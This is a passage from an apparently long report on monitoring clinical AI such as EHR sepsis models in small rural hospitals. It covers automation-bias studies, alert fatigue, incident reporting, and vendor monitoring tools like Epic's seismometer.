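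Hospitals could do this without sharing patient records. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026), which isn't about health care, develops a version that needs only summary figures from each site. In its simulations, hierarchical models fitted to individual records had the largest advantage when sites were small. For a sepsis model, each hospital could report just two numbers: how many sepsis cases it had and how many of them the model caught.

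The average may hide a hospital with a real problem. If the model truly catches only 43% of cases there, the estimate of 54% is falsely reassuring. A partial safeguard, used in the Bristol analysis, is to predict each hospital's result from all the others and check whether its actual result conflicts with the prediction. With 21 cases, only a large conflict would be detectable. The hospitals also need to use the same definition of sepsis and comparable thresholds.

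Pooling works best for a fault that affects every hospital at once, such as a bad software update. Seventeen hospitals with 21 cases a year each would collect the necessary 85 in about three months, while one hospital alone would need four years. But if a laboratory change at one of the 17 stopped its model from catching any cases, the pooled sensitivity would fall only from 60% to 56%. That hospital would have to find the fault in its own alert counts and charts.

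## Whether clinicians notice wrong recommendations

When people raise concerns about clinical models, vendors and hospitals often respond that a doctor or nurse reviews every output. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, cautions that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. The 25-bed hospital depends on this review more than most, because only its doctors and nurses see the sepsis model's output.

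A clinician reviewing a model's outputs can reject a bad recommendation for one patient after examining the patient and reading the chart. To notice that the model has become less accurate overall, the clinician would need to remember many patients, including some for whom no alert appeared.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse rejecting a bad recommendation. The nurse, Adam Hart, was helping in a Nevada emergency department when an alert flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, realized that the fluid could end up in her lungs, and refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. She may well have had sepsis, in which case the alert was right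 and only the treatment required by the protocol was wrong. Either way, the hospital could not tell from this episode how accurate the model was.

### Trials with wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average reasoning score of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

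These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed group came with good advice and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. But the trial had no comparison group without AI, so part of the gap may exist because good advice helped one group, not because bad advice harmed the other.

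*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured how clinicians performed both with and without AI. The study showed real cases of acute respiratory failure to 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. For each patient, the clinicians chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. They treated three patients without AI, then six with a model that scored the likelihood of each condition. In three of those six cases, the model had made at least one potentially harmful prediction. These errors were the model's own rather than invented for the study. One group saw the wrong predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place.

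The table covers only the predictions that the researchers' system classed as potentially harmful, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatment withheld | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when they saw wrong predictions. The drop was 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 10 among physicians, though the study was too small to test that difference formally. Small rural hospitals often rely on nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians always reviewed the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain a little of the drop.

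Nurses are usually the first to receive a sepsis alert. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on ten historical patients. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that each patient was heading for an emergency. Depending on the condition, they had no AI help, a predicted chance of an emergency, notes highlighting the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the more accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, but the most misleading ones reduced it by more than 100%. Because a fall of more than 100% is only possible on a measure that can go below zero, participants presumably ended up more worried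 about stable patients than about those in danger. Most participants were undergraduates, and experienced nurses might be misled less.

### Mistakes that people and models share

Clinicians sometimes agree with a wrong model because they would have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses, and in others it ran unseen in the background. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it wasn't. The difference could be due to chance. (The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.)

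*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of a model that helps pathologists diagnose lung disease. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, a correct diagnosis became incorrect. By comparison, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with AI assistance.

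The model was accurate and did far more good than harm for patients, but the pathologists ended up agreeing with about three quarters of its errors. Cases that are hard for the model are often hard for the reviewer too, so human review isn't an independent check.

Harm also depends on how often a model is wrong. In the Pakistani trial's flawed group, half the recommendations contained errors. Most hospitals would soon abandon a tool with that error rate. The trial measures how physicians respond to errors but can't be used to estimate how many patients a typical model would harm.

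### Reviewing AI-written text

Generative tools require a different kind of review, in which the clinician reads a draft and signs it. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a clinical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, and 75% of participants considered the drafts safe. On average, they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

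Most of these physicians would have said in a survey that the tool was working well. A small hospital that asks its doctors whether the note-writing assistant makes mistakes may get the same answer for the same reason.

### Earlier experiments

The recent trials build on two experiments from 2023. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed hospitalized patients with help from a model whose predictions were systematically biased for some of the patients. *AI Consilium* (2026) recounts that the biased predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations of the model's output did not remove the effect. Many people had expected explanations to expose a model that was relying on the wrong evidence.

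Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and showed them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

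| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The run of ten correct suggestions resembles the period before a clinical model drifts. Staff learn to trust the model while it works and have no particular reason to stop when a laboratory changes its units and the model's recommendations become unreliable.

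### What reduces automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence is good reason to reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the decision. It may therefore be possible to reduce the bias, and researchers have tested several ways to do so.

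Training is the safeguard hospitals try first. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of it, far more than a small hospital could give its night staff, but that wasn't enough to keep wrong recommendations from lowering their scores. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

A warning about a specific recommendation has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw both cues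 scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so either might account for the gain. The lights would presumably be less useful against an error that all three models share. A small hospital can't build such a system, but it could ask its vendor for one.

Explanations helped clinicians in one study but not in another. In Morey's study, the notes highlighting relevant data had very little influence once participants saw the predicted risk, even when the data contradicted it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis alone, or a ranked list of five with short justifications,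 did not significantly improve accuracy.

The paper attributes the gain partly to radiologists spotting GPT-4's errors, but its figures only weakly support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 31% of the time with a bare diagnosis. With a ranked list of diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time. These percentages rest on few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format. Still, the list looks like a worse safeguard than one might expect, since doctors learn to write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon.

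Citations can also lead clinicians to accept wrong AI answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then reconsider after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 instances, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 instances where they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. The citations weren't assigned at random, and harder questions may have produced both convincing sources and less confident physicians. Still, this kind of error is hard to prevent through training, because a reviewer who checks the source and finds that it seems to fit is already doing what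 a careful reviewer should do.

Those physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Deciding first is a popular suggestion, but it evidently doesn't fully protect against wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% cutoff to agree with the AI, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. The paper reports those 38 as a 7% rate of automation bias, but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was correct, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. *AI Consilium* mentions a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second opinion, but that doesn't show whether the order protects clinicians from bad advice.

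Nurses can't decide before seeing a sepsis alert, because the alert is meant for nurses who haven't yet thought of sepsis. Deciding first could work for discharge summaries, where a nurse could list the patient's allergies and medicines from the chart before opening the AI's version.

In Jabbour and colleagues' 2025 trial, hiding doubtful predictions brought unneeded treatment back to the level seen without AI, but clinicians still withheld needed treatment 42% of the time. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed in writing that it did not mean this. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which no product could do at the bedside.

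The best remedy for a small hospital is probably to tell staff how often the model is wrong. If nurses know that a sepsis model misses two cases in ten and that most of its alerts are false, they have a reason to examine a patient who looks ill even without an alert. The 25-bed hospital can't tell its nurses this because it has never measured either rate.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians can only overrule a model if they can still do the task without it. The best-known evidence that routine use erodes this ability comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% afterward.

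This was an observational study, and a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. The fall also doesn't imply that nurses who use a sepsis model lose the ability to recognize sepsis. A colonoscopy tool marks the screen throughout an examination, whereas a sepsis model produces only an occasional alert. Nurses also keep taking temperatures and talking to patients whether or not the model works. They are more likely to lose the habit of screening for sepsis manually. If a hospital dropped manual screening when it turned on the alerts, a nurse hired since then may never have done it.

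### Noticing that a model has become worse

Suppose the 25-bed hospital has 111 sepsis cases a year, like the critical access hospitals in Dutta's study, and 20 nurses share them equally, so each sees five or six. If the model catches 82% of cases, a nurse sees about one miss a year. If a fault lowers that to 45%, the nurse sees about three. One of the three might have been on a busy night, and the nurse might have recognized another so early that the missing alert didn't seem to matter. No individual nurse has much reason to suspect the model, though together they have seen about 60 misses instead of 20.

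The nurses also don't see all the misses, because a missed case produces no alert. The *International AI Safety Report* summarizes research on older automated systems, which found that users overlook problems the system doesn't flag. Some patients leave for a larger hospital before anyone diagnoses them, and others go home and come back during a different shift.

Clinicians have fewer chances to notice errors when a condition is rarer. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined two emergency departments in a large children's health system, where an alert interrupted nurses whenever a score passed the threshold. The departments had 331,061 visits after the alert was introduced, and 1,114 of them, or about one in 300, involved sepsis. A nurse who saw ten children a shift would see one with sepsis every 30 shifts on average.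 The researchers compared the model's scores with records and found that it performed worse than its vendor had reported. The nurses had little reason to complain, because children with sepsis received fluids almost 17 minutes sooner after the alerts began.

Clinicians notice more easily when a model sends too many alerts than when it sends too few. Nurses at the University of Michigan noticed the surge in sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic. At UC Davis Health in California, nurses on a bone marrow transplant unit found that a wearable sensor called BioButton sent vague alerts that often led to no useful finding. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that nurses were recognizing the sickest patients faster than the device did. The hospital dropped it after about a year, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The device had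 run alongside the usual monitors, so staff could compare the two. Because it was a pilot, managers had already planned to decide whether to keep it, whereas no such decision is scheduled for a sepsis model that came with the EHR.

### When most alerts are false

Staff who receive mostly false alarms can start dismissing alerts without looking into them. This alert fatigue is the opposite of automation bias. Hospitals had this problem long before AI. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

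A high override rate can result from good judgment. If 10% of a model's alerts are right, a nurse with perfect judgment will dismiss the other 90%. If the model deteriorates until only 5% are right, the same nurse will dismiss 95%. The nurse would hardly be able to notice that change, though an analyst with thousands of logged alerts could detect it. A nurse who receives 20 alerts a month would see an average of two real cases a month before the decline and one after it. Even before the decline, chance alone would produce one real case or none in about 39% of months.

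Staff who dismiss alerts quickly also learn less about the model. A nurse who closes an alert after two seconds doesn't find out whether the patient had sepsis, so neither a correct alert nor a false one adds to what the nurse knows. Hospital rules can prevent this at a price. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated in *Scientific American* that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires staff to evaluate every one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. (Kaiser said it rigorously tests and continuously monitors these systems.)

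A sepsis model whose alerts were right half the time would be excellent. At the alert rates described earlier for Epic's second version, a nurse who investigated every alert would examine between 20 and 35 patients for each real case. A small hospital with two nurses on duty could not keep that up for long. Staff would have complained routinely about false alarms since the first month, so when the model gets worse, new complaints will be hard to distinguish from the old ones.

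### From a suspicion to an incident report

Staff who suspect a fault in a model would usually report it through the hospital's incident reporting system, where they describe errors, injuries and near misses. Suppose a nurse at the 25-bed hospital finds a patient confused and feverish, calls the doctor and starts treatment for sepsis, and the model never produced an alert. To report a possible fault in the model, the nurse has to remember that an alert should have appeared and regard its absence as an incident. If the nurse files a report at all, they will more likely write "delay in treatment" and describe the patient.

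MedStar Health's safety reporting form lets staff indicate that AI may have been involved in an event, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research center at MedStar, calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else entirely. Duke Health is adding a similar flag, along with an inbox for lesser problems and clinical reviewers who understand AI. Nicoleta Economou, who leads Duke's evaluation program, said that many hospitals have no consistent way to trace an event to a particular AI system. Staff and patients may not even know that AI influenced the care.

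Hospital leaders are often no better informed. The patient safety organization ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. Another 35% were unsure. The survey was small, and people who had seen AI errors may have been more likely to respond, so the 31% isn't a reliable estimate of the national rate. The 35% is more informative because reading incident reports is part of these respondents' jobs.

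In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Taylor (2025) made a first, preliminary search for AI-related events in Pennsylvania's database of hospital safety reports. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* calls this database the largest of its kind in the country. Any count from such a search is a minimum, because it can include only events that someone connected with AI and described well enough for a researcher to recognize.

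At the 25-bed hospital, the report about the 3 a.m. patient goes to the quality nurse. To learn whether the model failed, the quality nurse needs the patient's scores from that night, the inputs behind them, the threshold and the software version, none of which are on the form. If the score was 8 and the threshold was 9, the model worked as designed and the threshold may be too high. If the score was 2 because the temperature feed was blank, the fault could affect every patient. The report reads the same in both cases, so the quality nurse needs the stored data to tell them apart and has to get it before the platform deletes it.

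The number of reports is also a poor signal. If staff report one miss in ten, which may be an overestimate, the quality nurse receives two reports a year while the model catches 82% of sepsis cases, and six a year after that share falls to 45%. Someone who read all six together might see a pattern, but the reports would arrive about two months apart, under headings such as "delay in treatment" or "transfer to higher level of care", among reports of falls and medication errors.

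The form would be more useful if it asked whether an alert, a score or an AI-written text was involved or unexpectedly absent, and recorded the time. The quality nurse could then request the stored scores within a few days and keep these reports in one folder. None of this takes technical skill, but someone has to arrange access to the scores beforehand.

ECRI now accepts reports about AI through the confidential channel it has run for medical technology since 1972. Its engineers and clinicians investigate each report and follow up with the hospital that sent it. This gives small hospitals access to expertise they don't have, and ECRI may recognize a fault that several hospitals have each seen only once. But the channel still depends on someone at the hospital suspecting the model.

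### Nights, temporary staff and lone clinicians

None of the experiments described here was set in a small hospital or designed to compare night and daytime staffing. In most, participants read written cases with no other patients waiting. Any conclusions about a small hospital at night are therefore mostly inference.

Time pressure is the only relevant condition that a study varied directly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts working under a time limit gave in to wrong advice about as often as those without one, in roughly 7% of assessments, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did. In Jabbour and colleagues' 2025 trial, wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 9 points among those who had. The researchers did not test that difference, and the experienced users were also more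 likely to be older and to be physicians.

Hart's refusal in Nevada succeeded because a doctor was close enough to overhear it. In a small hospital at 3 a.m., the doctor may be at home and the only other nurse may be with another patient. A nurse who doubts an alert would then have to wake someone to disagree with a protocol, and following it is easier to defend the next morning. A nurse working alone also misses the casual conversations in which two nurses discover that neither has seen a sepsis alert all week.

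Temporary staff may find it even harder to notice changes. A nurse on a 13-week contract doesn't know how many alerts were normal last year, so even a large change may seem normal. However, temporary staff may be the only people on the ward who have recently used the same product at another hospital. If a traveling nurse remarks that sepsis alerts came much earlier at the last hospital, the cause may be a copied threshold or a broken data feed whose effects the permanent staff have got used to.

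Small hospitals have an advantage in that the same few nurses look after most of the patients and probably know the quality nurse by name. Asking nurses a question at each shift handover, such as whether anyone treated sepsis without an alert, would take less than a minute and would gather cases the model missed, which nurses otherwise see one at a time. It would also include the night shift, whose staff seldom meet the people who read the incident reports.

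## What vendors monitor and how their corrections reach customers

If every hospital's software sent the vendor the average of each model input once a night, the vendor could detect a change in laboratory units without knowing which patients had sepsis. For example, if the 25-bed hospital's laboratory switched its lactate results from mg/dL to mmol/L, the hospital's average would drop from 18 to 2, while the averages at 300 other hospitals might range from 12 to 25. Anyone reading the averages would see the drop the next morning.

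The vendor knows which inputs the model uses and when it released each version, and its customers together have far more cases than any single hospital. It could notice a bad update because the share of patients flagged would change at many hospitals in the same week. Epic had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. University researchers had to assemble data from nine hospitals to learn that Epic's first sepsis model did worse where more patients had cancer, the University of Michigan reported. Epic could in principle make the same comparison across hundreds of hospitals.

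Comparing scores would be harder than comparing inputs. The study by Wong and colleagues showed that after local training, the same score means different things at different hospitals, so a vendor would have to compare each hospital's scores with that hospital's own earlier ones. A computer could still easily do this every night, but the main EHR vendors' public documents don't describe anything like it. They mostly describe software for hospitals to run themselves.

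### Who can see the data

Measuring a sepsis model's accuracy requires its scores, the inputs behind them and a list of patients who had sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the EHR stored a new score for every adult patient every 15 minutes, and Dutta and colleagues wrote database queries to extract the scores and the clinical data. In the blog post *Healthcare AI Infrastructure Overview*, eotles writes that people who can't write such queries usually ask their hospital's Epic analysts, who will probably send a spreadsheet. Staff at the 25-bed hospital can't do this because it employs no Epic analysts.

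Someone has to compile the list of patients with sepsis. Dutta's team turned three definitions of sepsis into queries and checked the results against 35 randomly chosen patient records. A vendor with access to every customer's database could run the same queries everywhere, but because hospitals name their tests and wards differently, someone would have to repeat the check against patient records at each hospital.

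Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025), a summary of how the company manages the risks of its predictive models, explains that many models run on data in the customer's own copy of the EHR, while others run on Epic's cloud. Epic obtains data for developing models under agreements with its customers. Some customers instead let a small group of Epic employees work on part of their records without the data leaving the customer's network. Epic prefers this arrangement when feasible, which depends on what data the customer has and whether the customer's patients are diverse enough for a useful check of fairness. A small rural hospital is probably a poor candidate on both counts.

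Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a vendor that handles a hospital's patient records may use them only as the law and its contract with the hospital allow. The contract can let the vendor combine several hospitals' records to analyze the quality of their care. HIPAA therefore permits vendor monitoring if the contract allows it. A vendor needs this permission even if it hosts the records, as MEDITECH, an EHR vendor with many rural customers, does for hospitals that choose its cloud subscription over a perpetual license.

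Hospitals also have trouble checking what vendors do internally. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that vendors' data governance and the integrity of their models are difficult to verify.

### Epic's monitoring tools

Two Epic clinicians wrote in the company's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), published a week after the Michigan study, that predictive models need local analysis and tuning. They pointed to a "validation utility" that every health system could use to see how well the sepsis model identified cases among its own patients. Epic has since added monitoring tools that detect shifts in a model's inputs and problems with its settings or operation. These should catch the lactate fault if somebody at the hospital opens them and knows what a normal lactate input looks like.

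Epic evaluates its own models every three or six months to decide which to improve and which to withdraw. Its risk summary doesn't specify which hospitals' patients these evaluations cover. This matters because a model can do well across a sample of large hospitals while a broken data feed disables it at a small one. Epic also learns about problems through support visits and through the staff it assigns to each customer, who may review the customer's settings and the model's performance. For the 25-bed hospital, that assigned employee might be the only person with both the skill to check the model and a reason to visit, but the summary includes no schedule for these reviews.

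In May 2024 Epic released a free toolkit, called seismometer, that can test predictive models from any developer. Seth Hain, an Epic executive, said that its automation would spare hospitals' data scientists from mapping data themselves, the most time-consuming part of validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*. The remaining work is still considerable. Following the instructions in Epic's *Getting Started*, a hospital would:

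1. install the software, which is written in the programming language Python
2. save a table of predictions, with a row for each score, its time and the patient's details
3. save a second table of events, including who really had the condition and when
4. complete a configuration file that defines the patient groups and outcomes to compare
5. run the analysis, and repeat it with new data to monitor the model over time.

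In the manual's example, one patient scores 0.5 at 8:00 and 0.99 at 8:15. The events table records that the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition at 10:36 and a CDC definition at 10:45. The toolkit can match the scores to the events and calculate the model's performance, but it can't determine which definition is right, and a model's results can differ a good deal between the two. The model's developer should supply much of the configuration file. The hospital has to collect the data, and its vendor may have instructions for this.

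Corey Miller, an Epic vice president, told Fierce Healthcare that the toolkit was mainly for data scientists and clinicians, though he hoped clinicians without a data science background could use it too. Its first study sites were Duke Health and the University of Wisconsin's health system, which both have plenty of technical staff. Researchers planned to share the results with Epic to make the toolkit easier to use in community and rural settings.

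Some people objected that a vendor shouldn't supply the test for its own products. Miller replied that the toolkit was "completely agnostic" to Epic's code and worked equally well on other developers' models. Publishing the code reasonably addresses the worry about hidden favoritism, because anyone can check the calculations. The conflict of interest hardly matters, though, for a hospital with nobody to run the toolkit. The toolkit covered only predictive models at its release, but by 2025 Epic had added a tool for assessing AI-written patient summaries.

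### Tools from other vendors

Oracle Health, another large EHR vendor, assigns more of the monitoring to its own staff, at least as it describes the process. According to its summary (Oracle Health, 2024), health and data science experts review each AI product before release, and the product's developers must write a plan for monitoring its data inputs and performance afterward. The summary doesn't mention reports to customers about how a model performs at their hospital. Customers do get model cards, short documents that describe what information a model uses, and users can send feedback on a card through Oracle Health's *DSI Reference Library*. A nurse could learn from a card that the model uses lactate, but not that the lactate feed has broken.

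MEDITECH's *Clinical Decision Support* describes standard surveillance rules, including ones for sepsis, that customers can use as they are, adapt or replace. MEDITECH may never have tested the adapted versions. In the company's *Thoughts on the HHS RFI on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), research analyst Alex Brinkert writes that AI requires "ongoing evaluation and maintenance" to deal with drift and bias. Brinkert argues that smaller organizations need dedicated funding for this, along with federal grants for technical assistance. The average margin of rural healthcare organizations is below 1%, and roughly half lose money. Because MEDITECH has so many rural customers, Brinkert's argument suggests that the company doesn't expect either them or itself to pay for all the monitoring.

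The simplest tool comes from CPSI, which sells mainly to small hospitals. CPSI's *DSI Dashboard and Feedback Report* (2024) describes a screen that shows how often each alert appeared, how many alerts staff acknowledged and what comments they left. A user can select a month and export the figures. A quality nurse could do this unaided, and a sudden change in the count would be worth a phone call. But the dashboard counts alerts, and the control chart described earlier needs the number of patients flagged. The dashboard also contains no diagnoses, so it can't show whether the alerts were correct.

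Imaging AI has the same division of labor. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, most of the radiologists interviewed thought vendors and healthcare providers should share responsibility for monitoring, and several gave providers the larger part. One didn't want to leave vendors to "mark their own homework". Since radiologists' corrections are valuable to the vendor, the interviewers also asked whether hospitals should be compensated for them, and two participants thought that would be fair, perhaps through a discount or paid research time. A discount could help a small hospital free some of a radiologist's time to check the AI, though a hospital that sends its scans to an outside radiology company would also need that company's cooperation.

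Someone has to read the output of all these tools. Monitoring after installation often amounts to "Dashboards no one has staff to act on", according to slides published by the National Academies. Even large hospitals have struggled with this. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* quotes a chief medical informatics officer at a major academic center as saying that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and reports that the first improvement was a check once a year. The University of Wisconsin's health system now combines dashboards with weekly reviews, according to *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a 2026 review that treats monitoring as recurring work. To help small hospitals, a vendor could have its own staff read the dashboards and phone the hospital when something looks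 wrong.

### The work of local training

Local training could improve a model that fits a hospital's patients badly, and repeating it could correct some kinds of drift. At Mass General Brigham, Epic had already determined the type of model, its inputs and the settings that control how it learns. Hospital staff then matched each input to its local equivalent. If a laboratory records lactate under three test names, someone has to find all three. If they missed the one that the emergency department uses, the model would lack lactate results for many of the patients who most need an alert.

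The staff then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. The system's two critical access hospitals alone would have needed about ten years to supply that many, and the oldest records would have been out of date by then.

If the pair collected only Epic's recommended minimum of 35,000 encounters, the training data would include about 320 cases of sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. If sepsis was as common in early 2023 as in the later study, Mass General Brigham's training data had more than 7,000. With only about 320 cases, a flexible model can easily learn coincidences, such as a run of septic patients from one nursing home, and predict badly when the next year's patients are different.

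Epic works with customers as they set up a model and inspects how they have configured its inputs. For a small hospital, this could be the most valuable part of the service, because a second person checks the mapping. But this check happens during installation, so it wouldn't catch problems introduced by a new analyzer two years later.

Epic's risk summary doesn't specify what a hospital too small for local training should use. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals use a model trained on patients from the whole system. They supplied about 14,000 of the 250,000 training encounters, or 6%, if their share of encounters was the same in 2023 as in 2024. The model ranked patients at these two hospitals as well as it did across the system, so training on a larger partner's patients can work well.

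An independent hospital has no such partner unless it arranges one. It can install version 2 without local training, as in the Tufts test, though STAT reported that Epic recommends such training before clinical use. Or it can stay with version 1, which uses the same weights for every customer and needs no local training.

### From version 1 to version 2

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review in 2022 that it had released the new sepsis model to customers that August, while Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. Customers have been slow to adopt it, whichever date is correct.

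| Epic's count of organizations | Using version 1 | Using version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 125 | 78 |
| August 2025 | more than 100 | 95 (731 hospitals) |

Version 2 gained 17 organizations in those three months, or nearly six a month, up from an average of fewer than three a month before that. At the faster rate, the last version 1 customers would switch in early 2027 or later. This projection is rough because different researchers got the two counts from Epic, and the company may not have counted the same way each time. Some of the 17 may also have started with version 2 rather than switching from version 1.

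Epic gave no hospital count for the organizations still on version 1, so it is unclear whether they are small hospitals without informatics staff. Version 1 would be in use at little more than 100 hospitals if each organization had only one, and at about 800 if they were as large as the version 2 organizations, which average almost eight hospitals each. Small hospitals are less likely to use predictive models at all, which is another reason not to assume that the version 1 organizations are small.

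Large systems with plenty of expertise took a long time to switch. Four of them used version 1 for their alerts until they went live with version 2: Oregon Health & Science University in August 2023, MetroHealth in October 2023, Emory in August 2024 and the University of Michigan in November 2024. Michigan's researchers had published their criticism of version 1 in June 2021, more than three years before the hospital replaced it. Harris Health, the Texas county system that Ostermayer and colleagues studied, was also still using version 1 in 2023.

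Nobody seems to have asked the remaining version 1 customers why they haven't switched, but the steps required suggest some reasons. A hospital first needs an EHR release that includes the new model. *Coming Soon* (Filadora, Snyder and Donaldson, 2026) told medical staff at a health system in Buffalo, New York, that two new Epic models would start on April 28 and a third on June 16, after the next Epic upgrade. The hospital then has to match the inputs, train the model, test it and choose a new threshold, because an old threshold of 6 doesn't apply to the new model's scale. Staff need to learn what the new scores mean, and someone has to approve the change.

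This work takes analysts' time, which even a large hospital may prefer to spend on problems people are complaining about. Cautious hospitals may also have been waiting for evidence, since the first large outside test of version 2 appeared only in 2026. It is also hard to test the new model while the old one is in use. Wong's team would ideally have tested both versions silently at the same time, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care and couldn't turn them off.

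The new definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, took even longer to reach patients. Researchers published it in 2016. Epic told Becker's that the definition didn't exist when the company developed its first sepsis model, which hospitals began to use in 2018. Epic adopted the definition in version 2 in 2022, and Michigan's patients got a model trained on it in late 2024.

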